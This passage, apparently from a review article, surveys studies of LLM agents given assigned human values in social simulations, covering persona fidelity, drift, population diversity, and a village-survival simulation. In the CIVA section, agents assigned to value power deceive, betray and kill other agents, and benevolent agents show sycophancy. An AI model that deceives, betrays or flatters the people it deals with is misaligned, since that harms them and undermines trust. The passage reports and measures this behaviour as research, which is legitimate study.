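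Using questionnaires, Yehudai and colleagues found that value prompts shift models' answers about behaviour in human-like directions. Dong and colleagues tested whether agents also follow assigned priorities when they work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 each a ranking of five moral values that was very different from the model's usual one. They assigned the ranking either in a prompt or as a skill, a set of instructions built into the harness.

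When a prompt assigned the values, an average of 1.3 of the five ended up at their assigned rank. This is a poor result, since a random ordering would average one. But the measure gives no credit for near misses. In GPT-5.4, for instance, the prompt moved care from fifth place to second, which earned no credit because the target was first.

With skills, agents put an average of 3.7 values at the assigned rank, and GPT-5.4 reproduced the full order in one harness. The comparison somewhat favours skills, because the researchers used each model's best skill result from three harnesses but tested prompts only in the simple one. Still, the result shows that agents can act on an assigned ranking that differs sharply from their own. Experimenters who assign values only through a sentence in the prompt should not assume that their agents act on those values.

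Agents can also follow an assigned value too closely. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o played an IT worker after an exhausting day. The prompt set self-direction at 0.9 and varied hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent almost always went to the gym instead of resting when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and still did so 93% of the time at 0.6. A real person with the same values would presumably rest some evenings. The test assumes that going to the gym expresses self-direction, which is debatable because deciding to rest is also a free choice.

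### Why words and actions come apart

Training models to be helpful and considerate may make a villager told to value power act more moderately. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites research that found an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity, which tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant role. Such training could explain why power and achievement disappeared from GPT-4o's replies in VALDI, as Rakshit and colleagues suggest.

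*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into multiple-choice questions, with each option serving a different Schwartz value. Models could reliably match actions to values, but became less consistent when told to hold a value as a persona. The questions were identical, so unclear actions or the choice of options can't explain the drop.

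Helpfulness training can't be the whole explanation, however. It should push different models in roughly the same direction, but in ValueActionLens most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches went in the opposite direction from nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o kept going to the gym.

Ambiguity probably accounts for many of the remaining cases. The same value can lead to different behaviour in different places. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* gives the example that people in Turkey consider equality as important as people elsewhere do, but attach less importance to gender equality. At the lake, taking only two fish might express benevolence towards the neighbours, conformity to the quota or concern for one's own future supply. A researcher who has decided in advance that restraint means benevolence will think a security-minded villager who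 takes two fish is acting on the wrong value.

Forced choices add some error because a model that is nearly indifferent between two actions must still pick one, and the score counts that choice as a firm decision. But gaps between values and actions also appeared with six options in Lakerveld's study and with free text in VALDI, so offering more options doesn't remove them. Without a persona, Lakerveld's models most often agreed strongly with a value and then chose a mildly supportive action. People do the same when they care a great deal about the climate but only fly less instead of giving up flying.

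Judges also make mistakes. In VALDI, the judge's agreement with people was about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on how the text treated them. Zhang and colleagues report that the judging model in ValuePlanner, the design that chooses actions by a weighted sum of values, gave scores that correlated strongly with human judgements, but the check covered only 20 comparisons. Judges can't have caused the gap in ValueActionLens, where a program compared two recorded choices, although the labels on those choices could be wrong.

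### An experiment to separate the explanations

The fishing village is a simple place to test these explanations against each other, because a program can count the fish. A researcher would assign each villager a profile, let it take from zero to ten fish, and then change one part of the set-up at a time.

| Comparison | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a person with this profile would take, or act as that person | Predicts five fish, takes two | Training towards helpful conduct |
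| Make a large catch useful only for status, or also for feeding a sick neighbour | The gap shrinks when the catch can only bring status | Ambiguous actions |
| Name any number, or choose between two fish and eight | The gap appears only with two options | Forced choice |
| Have a judge read the villagers' diaries, or count the fish | The judge finds a gap that the catches don't show | Faulty scoring |

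The comparison between predicting and acting is the most informative, because it separates a model that can't predict what power-seekers do from one that can but doesn't act that way. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) used a similar design, asking models to predict their own moves in a game where one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return.

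The researcher could also ask the villagers how attractive they find each possible catch. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes a study in which people chose between two actions that expressed different values. Their values predicted their choices, but only through how attractive each option seemed to them. If a power-minded villager finds a catch of eight very attractive and still takes two, the prompt has changed its preferences but something else controls its actions.

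The agents should be compared with people whose values have been measured and who fish the same lake under the same rules for many days. If power-minded people take an average of 3.2 fish a day and benevolent people take 2.4, agents assigned those values should also differ by about 0.8 fish a day. No difference would mean that the assigned values had no effect on the catch, and a difference of four fish would mean that their effect was far too large.

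## Do assigned values last, and does the population stay diverse?

An agent in a simulated village might act on its assigned values on the first day but lose them after weeks of talking to its neighbours. Value drift is when an agent moves away from the profile it first expressed. *Stable Personas* (2026) explains that drift would be a problem for social simulation because a pattern that seems to emerge from interaction between unstable agents may only reflect their instability. A simulation can also fail because its agents are too much alike, even if each one seems normal on its own.

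### Expressing a profile and keeping it

Atif and colleagues measured how well agents express their values at the start and how far they drift from them later. They made an agent for each of about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey. Each agent's prompt contained a 100-word biography and the person's position on the two dimensions of the survey's cultural map (traditional versus secular-rational, and survival versus self-expression). On each dimension, a person could be at either end or balanced.

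Agents from different cultures then talked in pairs. Each conversation was about a claim that one of them had supposedly posted in a social-media group, on a subject such as the retirement age or automation in shops. Before each message, an agent estimated the other's values, judged how convincing the other was, and considered whether to change its own position. There were 3,895 conversations, and the average agent took part in six.

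Gemini 3 Flash rated each agent's values on a five-step scale, once based on the agent's first two conversations and once based on all of them. An agent counted as faithful if the first rating matched its assigned position, and as having drifted if the second rating differed from the first. Under the strict standard, an agent assigned traditional values had to be rated as leaning or strongly traditional. The lenient standard also accepted "balanced".

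| Model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) | Drifted later (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

By the strict standard, more than half the agents failed at the start with every model, and only about 2% to 6% drifted afterwards.

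The design probably makes drift look rarer than it was. The judge rated each agent's first two conversations and its whole history in the same response, and the whole history includes those two conversations, which are a third of the average agent's total. The prompt also told agents that values are "deeply ingrained" and change slowly. Although this is true of people, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have kept their values without the reminder. Comparing separate ratings of the first two and last two conversations would be a harder test.

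Errors by the judge may have made failure at the start look more common than it was. On a sample of 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It agreed much better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. Still, failure at the start was at least ten times as common as drift with every model, and the judge's errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

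### Which agents failed

Most of the failures were shifts toward traditional and survival values. At the start, 10% of the personas were assigned both. In the judge's final ratings, the share was 18% for GPT-4o, 37% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. The share of personas balanced on both dimensions fell from 20% to 13%, 8% and 7%, respectively. Since few agents drifted, most of this shift must already have been present in the first two conversations.

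The conversation topics may be partly responsible. Almost anyone discussing unemployment benefits or crop prices will talk about economic security, which the judge would count as a survival value. The same could happen in a fishing village, where a poor catch means hunger whatever a villager's values are.

Atif and colleagues also gave each persona a communication style. An instruction to be persuasive was the strongest predictor of failure, with an odds ratio of 5.0 for GPT-4o and 3.3 for the other two models. If half the agents with the comparison style failed, an odds ratio of 5 would mean that about 83% of the persuasive ones did. Because the styles were assigned at random, other differences between the personas are unlikely to explain this. The researchers suspect that an agent told to persuade falls back on arguments that would suit anybody. If so, the speeches of the villagers who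 campaign hardest for or against a fishing quota may reveal the least about their assigned values.

The biographical details in the prompts may also have lowered faithfulness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 82 personas whose prompts contained no demographic details. Strict faithfulness was 71% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma, well above the original figures for the first two models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models were bad at playing balanced personas and this set had a smaller share of them. It covered all nine combinations of values evenly, so only about 11% of the personas were balanced on both dimensions, compared with 20% in the full sample. Drift rose slightly, but only three to seven of the 82 personas drifted with each model.

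### Why another study reports 91%

In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report far better results with people from the same survey. They simulated 480 respondents, 40 from each of twelve countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash played fourteen experts, such as a criminologist and a sociologist of religion, who each summarised one part of a person's answers, and the summaries together formed that person's profile. Agents with these profiles then filled in the survey, and 90.78% of their answers matched the real person's.

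This test was easy because the agent's profile summarised the answers it had to give. The scoring was also lenient. On a scale from 1 to 10, any two answers from 1 to 4 counted as a match, and so did any two from 7 to 10. On a four-point scale, "agree" matched "strongly agree", so a random guess would be right half the time. The result shows that the summaries preserve most of the information in the answers and that the model can recover it.

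| | Atif and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the prompt | Positions on two broad dimensions | Detailed summaries covering 13 subjects |
| Task | Talk to strangers about a public issue | Fill in the same survey again |
| Counted as success | A judge recognises the assigned position | The answer falls in the same band as the person's |
| Success rate | 32% to 45% (strict) | 91% |

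The two results are compatible, because an agent can answer nine out of ten survey questions correctly and still sound like the other agents in conversation. Similarly, a model can state a value and then act against it.

Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test by removing one of the 13 subjects from the profile and asking about it. Agents given the expert summaries then matched 57.4% of answers, modestly more than the 52.1% for agents whose prompts listed the person's views as plain statements. Accuracy was highest for questions about security (71%) and lowest for those about national priorities (42%).

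Removing demographic details barely affected scores on the open-book test but lowered them on the harder one from 57.4% to 54.8%. The details served a different purpose here than in the study by Atif and colleagues, which found what looks like the opposite. A person's country and age can help an agent guess a missing answer, but an agent that has already been given its values doesn't need those clues, and they may lead it towards a stereotype.

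The closest thing to the conversations in the first study was a pair of debates, one on welcoming newcomers to the community and one on whether art should serve local values. Eight simulated people took part, along with a copy of the model that had no profile. Two language models rated, from 1 to 100, how well each person's arguments fitted the profile. Agents given expert summaries averaged 92 and 84, compared with 81 and 75 for agents given plain statements. Three human raters, who didn't know which method was which, also gave the agents with expert summaries higher scores in the first debate (90 against 82).

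These scores can't be compared directly with a faithfulness rate of 44%, since an agent whose arguments were only broadly consistent with its profile would still get about 50. They also cover the debate as a whole, so they don't show whether the agents' values faded. The agents' own ratings of the claim, which they updated over the 40 rounds, are better evidence of that. The simulated American and Russian natives stayed below 50 out of 100 on welcoming newcomers throughout, while the model without a profile was always the most welcoming. But only one participant spoke in each round, so each made four or five speeches on average, and holding a position for that long is much easier than holding it through months of village life.

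### Reading values from what agents write

A villager that spends its days fishing and talking doesn't fill in questionnaires, so researchers need to infer its values from the text it produces. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the text into short statements about what the writer did, wanted or cared about.
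2. A second model, trained for the purpose, decides which values each statement bears on. For each of those values it estimates the probability that the statement supports the value and the probability that it opposes it.
3. The score for a statement is the first probability minus the second, and the writer's score for a value is the average over all the relevant statements.

For example, if three statements in a villager's diary are about benevolence and score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2, the villager's benevolence score is 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

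Older methods of measuring values count words from a fixed list. Ye and colleagues give the example of a child's diary that mentions handing found money to a police officer and hoping to do well in an exam. Their method identifies benevolence and achievement, among other values, whereas the older method identifies power because "money" is on its list.

The second model correctly judged whether a statement supported or opposed a value 91.5% of the time. The evidence that the final scores measure a person's values is weaker. In 791 blogs, the new scores for Schwartz's four higher-order values correlated with the word-count scores for the same values at only 0.04 to 0.09. Word counting may well be the cause of these low correlations, given how it handles the diary. Comparing both sets of scores with the bloggers' own questionnaire answers would show which method measures their values more accurately.

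### More reasoning, less variety

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* used this method to compare agents with real people. Its benchmark, CVABench, contains 1.1 million records of Yelp reviews, Reddit comments and Foursquare visits to places from 15,571 users. An agent received part of a user's history and had to produce the next review, comment or visit. The researchers then inferred values from both the agents' and the real users' behaviour.

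The experiment tested whether agents become more realistic when they reason more about their values. In each round of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini proposed two alternatives to its current action, rated how well each of the three fitted the assigned values, and kept the best. The table gives the standard deviation of the agents' inferred values across the population, scaled so that the figure for real users is 100.

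| Rounds of reasoning | Average over ten values | Power | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 41 | 219 |
| 1 | 76 | 37 | 173 |
| 2 | 65 | 26 | 148 |
| 4 | 59 | 22 | 154 |
| 8 | 51 | 9 | 125 |

Average spread fell from 7% above the human level to 41% below it after four rounds, and to about half the human level after eight. The paper reports the 7% and 41% figures as differences in variance in its main results, but as differences in standard deviation in its detailed results. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so if the detailed results are correct, the variance after four rounds was about 65% below the human level.

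The averages also hide large errors in opposite directions. Without reasoning, the agents' average spread was close to that of people, but they varied more than twice as much as people on security and less than half as much on power. A researcher who needs a realistic mix of power-seekers should check the spread of scores on power.

The reasoning procedure may explain why variety shrinks. Suppose an agent playing a benevolent villager considers taking two, four or six fish. If it always chooses the option that best fits benevolence, it takes two every day, whereas a benevolent person sometimes takes six. Each extra round of reasoning gives the agent another chance to find a more extreme option. Reasoning raised the share of correctly predicted star ratings in reviews from 36% to 42% after four rounds, but the share of Reddit comments with the right sentiment fell from 38% to 31%.

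Studies using other methods also commonly find a lack of variety. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites six comparisons in which language models' responses varied less than people's. *Population Fidelity* (2026) notes that models can come close to a population's average answer while missing the range of opinion and the differences between demographic groups. Correlations between answers are also hard to reproduce. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced those in the World Values Survey, and in another comparison a statistical model without a language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

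### How lost spread changes a result

A simulated village can match a real village's average rating of a proposal and still get the vote wrong. Suppose twenty real villagers rate a proposed quota from 0 to 10 and vote for it if their rating is above 5. Twelve are mildly against it, at 4.5, and eight are strongly in favour, at 8.25. The average is 6, but the quota loses by 12 votes to 8.

Now suppose the simulated villagers have the same average but only 60% of the spread, about what remained after four rounds of reasoning. Each rating moves towards 6:

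simulated rating = 6 + 0.6 × (real rating − 6)

The twelve opponents move from 4.5 to 5.1 and the eight supporters from 8.25 to 7.35. All twenty now vote yes, so the researcher reports unanimous support for a quota that the real village would reject.

The error can be just as large when people copy one another. In a standard model of how behaviour spreads, each villager breaks the quota once a certain number of others, the villager's threshold, have done so. Suppose the thresholds in the real village are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19. The villager with a threshold of 0 breaks the quota first, then the villager with a threshold of 1 does, and so on until nobody obeys it. A simulated village where ten villagers have a threshold of 9 and ten have a threshold of 10 has the same average threshold, 9.5, but everyone keeps obeying the quota because nobody is willing to break it first.

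Too much spread can cause the opposite mistake by creating a rebel the real village doesn't have. Researchers should therefore compare the whole distribution with human data and look most carefully at the people near the tipping point of a vote or a habit.

### Letting a second model choose

The Context-Value-Action study aims to restore variety by using one model to propose actions and another to choose among them. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on real users' records to propose realistic actions, then trained a second model, the verifier, to pick one.

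To train the verifier, the researchers generated five possible actions for each situation and ranked them by how closely their wording resembled what the user had written. The verifier learned to score the closest action above the least close, given the situation and the user's values. It therefore learned from people's behaviour rather than from a language model's idea of how a benevolent person behaves. Similar wording is a crude guide to values, though, since "I loved the quiet terrace" and "I hated the quiet terrace" differ by only one word.

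The researchers tested the systems on users whose records they had kept out of training.

| System | Backbone model | Correct star ratings | Correct next places | Spread compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 4% | +7% |
| Prompted, four rounds of reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 2% | −41% |
| Fine-tuned, no verifier | Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 23% | +28% |
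| Fine-tuned, with verifier | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 32% | +1% |

Comparing the full system with the prompted agents shows little about the verifier's effect, because the backbone models differ and only Qwen was trained on the users' records. In the last two rows, which give a fairer comparison, the verifier raised accuracy on both tasks and brought the spread from 28% too high to almost exactly right. Most of the gain in star-rating accuracy came from fine-tuning, which raised Qwen's from 22% to 43%.

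The +1% is also an average over ten values. The study breaks the spread down by value only for the prompted agents. Without reasoning, their average was nearly perfect despite serious errors on individual values, so the verifier's average could hide errors too. This remedy also needs data that few modellers have. Using it in the fishing village would require thousands of records of what real fishers did.

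### Groups drawn from many cultures

Researchers often try to get a diverse population by giving agents different nationalities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested how well this works. They told five agents to answer as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and gave them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The difference between two agents is

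difference = 100 × √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √Σ(Δₖ)²

where xₖ and yₖ are their answers to question k and Δₖ is the largest possible gap on that question. If two agents answer three four-point questions with 1, 2, 4 and 3, 2, 3, the gaps are 2, 0 and 1, and the difference is 100 × √5/√27, or 43. The group's diversity is the average over all pairs.

The most common human answers in the five countries gave a diversity of 44.1. None of the 18 backbone models reached that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.4, and GPT-5.4 scored 25.1, less than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Some of the models' diversity was random variation, since groups still scored between 5 and 15 when Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese.

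The human figure may be somewhat inflated because the measure compares only each country's most common answer. If 51% of Brazilians and 49% of Mexicans agree with a statement, the two countries count as opposites even though their populations answered almost identically. The measure also ignores differences within a country, which a village simulation would need most. Even so, measuring a group's diversity can reveal a problem that testing agents one at a time would miss, because across the 18 models, diversity had almost no relation to how closely agents matched their own countries (a correlation of −0.12).

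Running the agents on different backbone models helped a little. Xu and colleagues evaluated all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five agents. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single-model group, but still more than six points below the human figure. Part of that gain may be luck, because the combination was the best of so many.

Mixing models can also add diversity that doesn't come from the assigned values. If every power-minded villager runs on one model and every benevolent villager on another, a difference in their catches may come from the models rather than their values. Experimenters who mix models should assign them at random within each value group.

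Contact with other agents reduced diversity further. Xu and colleagues showed each agent the others' answers, told it that it could consider them, and asked the question again. Diversity fell in every group they tested, by 1.27 points on average, and didn't return to its starting level in four more rounds. The agents never argued with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much a debate would change diversity. The drop is small compared with the diversity already missing at the start, which fits the finding by Atif and colleagues that most of the damage comes early.

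Xu and colleagues then tested whether diversity affects a group decision, using participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. Each agent chose four projects out of thirteen, such as mental health services, security cameras and a religious heritage festival, and repeated the choice twenty times. The researchers compared the most and least diverse sets of five countries, running all the agents on Claude Opus 4.7. The less diverse group gave most of its votes to a few projects, while the more diverse group spread its votes more widely. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed the same pattern.

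The two groups came from different countries, however, so the votes may reflect what people in those countries care about. Xu and colleagues don't claim that diversity caused the difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the same five countries, vary the diversity of the agents' answers by changing the backbone models, and compare the votes with those of real people from those countries.

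## What happens to a simulated society when its members' values change?

Agents' assigned values can affect a whole village even when the agents express them imperfectly. Three studies tested this by giving separate societies different values and comparing the results. No agent received new values partway through a run. The studies looked at whether a community survived, what rules its members proposed, and how much they trusted one another.

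### A community that can starve

Zhang and colleagues built CIVA to find out which values a society of AI agents needs. In the main experiments, 25 residents running on GPT-4o share three workplaces for 50 or 100 days. Each starts with 7 to 9 units of cash, spends about 1 unit a day to stay alive, and dies if it can't pay. A workplace divides its output equally among its workers:

output = C / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (n − 6)))

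where C is the workplace's capacity and n is the number of workers. With a capacity of 12, six workers produce 12 × 0.5 = 6 units, or 1 unit each. Twelve workers produce 10.3 units, or 0.86 each, which is less than any of them needs. Zhang and colleagues meant this curve to make residents gather in sufficient numbers without overcrowding. With these settings, however, the wage falls with every extra worker, even from the first to the second, so company at work never raises a resident's pay.

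Each day, residents write down private thoughts, exchange short messages, and choose one main action. They can commit to a workplace, pay to raise a new resident, explore the town, or do nothing. They can also give cash away, attack somebody, or propose that their workplace take over another. They remember the last three days.

An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker is richer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(attacker's cash − victim's cash))

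A resident with 9 units who attacks one with 7 has an 88% chance of killing the victim and taking all its cash. An attacker loses nothing if the attack fails, so the main deterrent is the risk of retaliation by the victim or its friends.

The main measure is the average population over the run, divided by the starting population. If a community has 25 residents for 20 days and 10 for the next 30, it scores (20 × 1 + 30 × 0.4)/50 = 0.64. The score can exceed 1 because residents can raise newcomers. A community that kills five residents and immediately raises five others scores the same as one where nobody died.

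Scarcity is part of the design. The three workplaces have a combined capacity of 25 units a day, about what 25 residents consume, and they never quite reach full output. If the capacity were split equally and eight residents worked at each workplace, each resident would earn 0.67 units a day and slowly starve. If one workplace took over the other two, 24 workers would each earn 1.04 units. Some deaths are therefore likely whatever the residents value, and a takeover is one of the best ways to keep a large community alive.

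### Holding a value and rejecting it

GPT-4o wrote two prompts for each of Schwartz's ten values. For benevolence, one prompt describes somebody who cares for the people close to them and offers loyalty and support. The other, which Zhang and colleagues call "without" benevolence, describes somebody who is indifferent to others' needs and pursues their own advantage, so it assigns the opposite of benevolence rather than just omitting it. Similarly, a resident "without" power believes in equality and mutual respect, and one "without" tradition prefers innovation and reform.

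The researchers checked the prompts by having GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Medium 3 answer two values questionnaires under each one. On average, the targeted value moved in the intended direction by 38% to 49% of the scale. But the shifts were unequal in the two directions. GPT-4o rated benevolence 5.48 out of 6 without a prompt, 5.93 when the prompt emphasised it and 1.21 when the prompt rejected it. The difference between a benevolent community and one that rejects benevolence therefore comes mostly from the rejection.

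The researchers also checked whether related values moved as expected from Schwartz's circle. Emphasising power, for instance, should lower benevolence. The scores were 0.47 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that every related value moved in the expected direction. Random movements would score about 0.5, though Zhang and colleagues call their scores high. Steering one value often has side effects on others, and the prompts evidently did here, so a collapse after residents reject benevolence may not be due to benevolence alone.

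Zhang and colleagues describe the residents' behaviour as autonomous and free of role-play instructions. The residents have no age, job or life story, but their prompt includes an instruction to stay fully in character, repeated in capital letters. This probably gave the values more influence than stating the values alone would have.

### Which values mattered

In the first experiment, all residents of a community received the same prompt, and the researchers ran each condition three times. Communities that rejected benevolence or security collapsed quickly, while those that held these values were stable. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, and conformity made almost no difference.

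More surprisingly, communities that rejected tradition grew briefly and then stabilised, while those that emphasised it stayed smaller. Judging by the logs, this may be because residents who valued tradition kept to their existing ties and were slow to accept newcomers.

Three runs are very few when one early killing can affect everything that follows. Selecting the largest effects among ten values also tends to exaggerate them. The benevolence result has the most support because it recurred in smaller communities, with 100 residents, and with Mistral Medium 3 as the underlying model. There is much less evidence on security and stimulation.

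Changing values also affected outcomes that the population score doesn't measure. Emphasising tradition made the distribution of cash more equal, raising the score from about 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. Emphasising power shrank the largest group in which messages could reach everyone from 95% to 80% of residents. It also increased output per resident, but this may be only because fewer residents were left, since wages fall with every extra worker.

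### Where are the tipping points?

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of residents who received a value prompt, testing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in communities of 15. The population score changed abruptly when about 25% of residents rejected benevolence, and when about 75% emphasised power. When everyone held benevolence, the score was nearly twice as high as when 75% did. The paper's appendix differs on some of these shifts, placing the changes for benevolence and tradition at around 50% and describing the power communities as already close to extinction at that level.

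The data are too sparse to locate the thresholds. There were again only three runs at each level, and a quarter of 15 residents is fewer than four. Each resident receives the prompt with a probability equal to the stated share, so a 25% community could easily contain two residents with the prompt in one run and five in the next. A seemingly sudden drop between two tested levels could also be a steady decline that tests at intermediate levels would have revealed.

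Another experiment estimated how many members a community could lose and still survive. Half the residents received a value prompt, and communities started with between 3 and 33 members. For each population size, the researchers calculated whether communities tended to grow or shrink. They found a large, stable size that communities returned to and a smaller, critical size below which they tended to die out. The safety margin is the difference between the two. For example, a community that is stable at 25 members and starts to die out below 6 has a margin of 19.

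| Prompt given to half the residents | Safety margin | Day-to-day correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The last column shows the correlation between the population's deviation from its average on one day and its deviation the next day. A correlation nearer 1 means the population recovers more slowly from a disturbance, which can be a sign that collapse is near. Both measures rank the four conditions in the same order, but they come from the same simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a second experiment would be.

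Emphasising power kept populations low, but rejecting it made them more fragile. In the logs, residents who rejected power defended equality so firmly that they had little incentive to expand. Under the wage formula, taking over another workplace can save a community from starvation, but residents who object to domination are unlikely to propose it, which may also help explain the fragility.

### Lies, alliances and flattery

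Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs in three-day segments and count seven kinds of behaviour between residents. Emphasising power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each), while rejecting it correlated with less (−0.87 for betrayal and −0.97 for deception). In one case, a resident assigned to value power invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the resident it had invited.

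Some of the other links were less expected. Emphasising power also went with more cooperation (0.67), and tradition had a stronger link (0.93). But GPT-5 was instructed to count proposals for joint attacks as cooperation, so power-seeking residents who proposed attacking a neighbour together could raise the total. Emphasising benevolence went with more sycophancy (0.79). The published example of sycophancy is a message that praises another resident's strength and proposes a supportive alliance, which could be flattery or friendliness.

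GPT-5 could compare each resident's private thoughts with its messages, which makes lies easier to detect. But those thoughts often mention the assigned value, so GPT-5 could probably infer the expected behaviour. The researchers checked 30 of the three-day extracts by hand and found no errors, but if 5% of all extracts contained an error, a sample of 30 would still contain none about a fifth of the time. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* also warns that using language models as judges often hides how rigidly agents behave. The population results are more reliable because a program counts deaths, which requires no interpretation.

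### Newer models and larger groups

The Mistral runs showed similar patterns, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the exact thresholds depend on the model. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 are both well behind current models. The more recent *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a community of newer models might behave without assigned values. Six agents start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, a disaster may destroy everything the agents have kept. The researchers varied its probability from 0 to 1.

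One study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share, 20 units, at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and every unit they gave was wasted. Several could work out which strategy would earn more but kept contributing the same amount. A community of such agents may survive because its members share by habit, whatever the danger. In CIVA, a prompt to reject benevolence may similarly have disrupted a habit of the model.

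Huynh and colleagues also found that most models gave less in the game without risk when told in the prompt that only the agent's own payoff mattered. They assigned no Schwartz values, so this result supports only the general point that instructions about goals can still affect newer models.

The game also shows that a tipping point can come from the rules. If all six agents give exactly 20 units, the pool reaches the target of 120, but if one of them holds back 2 units in the last round, the pool stops at 118 and the group fails. This small change has a large effect because any shortfall counts as failure. CIVA's thresholds may similarly depend on its wages, food costs and attacks as much as on its residents' values.

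Group size matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify or even reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. CIVA's larger experiment, with 100 residents, confirmed that benevolence helps. But it compared only holding the value with rejecting it, so it doesn't show whether a threshold found among 15 residents applies to 100.

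### Mixed groups that write rules

CIVA changes one value at a time, whereas *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mixture of values helps a group. The study used Llama-3.1-70B, now an old model, and assigned values through stories. A person labelled the values involved in each of 84 ethical dilemmas, such as a conflict between honesty and loyalty. The model turned the dilemmas into stories expressing a value, and a second model removed the implausible stories. Each agent then reflected on its story and described what it cared about. Some agents ended up with one main value and others with two neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism.

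The agents were in groups of 4, 10 or 30. Some groups shared a single higher-order value, such as conservation, and others had a balanced mix. Agents in control groups received only names and a little background. For 25 rounds the agents chose partners and talked about whatever they liked. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community, and the group discussed them briefly. The agents didn't vote on the rules or live under them.

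Balanced groups did best on a combined score for the depth of their conversations, the quality of their rules and their resilience. Groups with one shared orientation came next, and the control groups came last. Agents with two values proposed 20% to 30% more high-quality rules than agents with one.

The benefits of diversity and group size shrank as each increased. Going from a uniform to a moderately mixed group helped more than going from a moderate to a full mix, and growing from 4 to 10 agents helped more than growing from 10 to 30. Huang and colleagues report a plateau beyond about 30 agents, but they tested no larger groups. They also conclude that extreme diversity causes instability, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the fully balanced groups scored highest.

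The control groups were not a fair comparison. Agents with values debated subjects such as voting and accountability, while the controls mostly made small talk. But an agent that has just read a story about an ethical dilemma has more to discuss, whatever its values. Comparing balanced groups with uniform ones is fairer because the agents in both had read stories.

The control groups and the groups with values differed less in the rules they proposed than in their conversations. The researchers sorted the rules by political philosopher: Rousseau for cooperation and consensus, Locke for individual rights and fair procedures, and Hobbes for order and hierarchy. Nearly 90% of the control groups' rules followed Rousseau, compared with 80% in the groups with values, where another 16% followed Locke. For groups of 30, which propose 60 rules each, that is a difference of about six rules. Agents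 who valued power or security leaned more towards Hobbes.

Huang and colleagues repeated only some conditions with new sets of agents, so parts of their ranking may come from a single group of agents. In a replication with current models, the agents could also be less diverse than people. Xu and colleagues found that this gap grew with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the number of agents, each with a different nationality, rose from 2 to 19. Adding members may therefore bring fewer new points of view to a group of agents than to a human group.

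### Do agents trust others who share their values?

Huang and colleagues noticed that agents with one main value mostly talked to others like themselves, while agents with two values linked the clusters. In human groups, shared values encourage trust. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) tested whether this is also true of agents, in English and Japanese.

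They first compared how well prompts controlled the values of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered the 40-portrait questionnaire after reading that they were a person who attached far more importance to one value. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

control score = average for the assigned value − average for all other portraits

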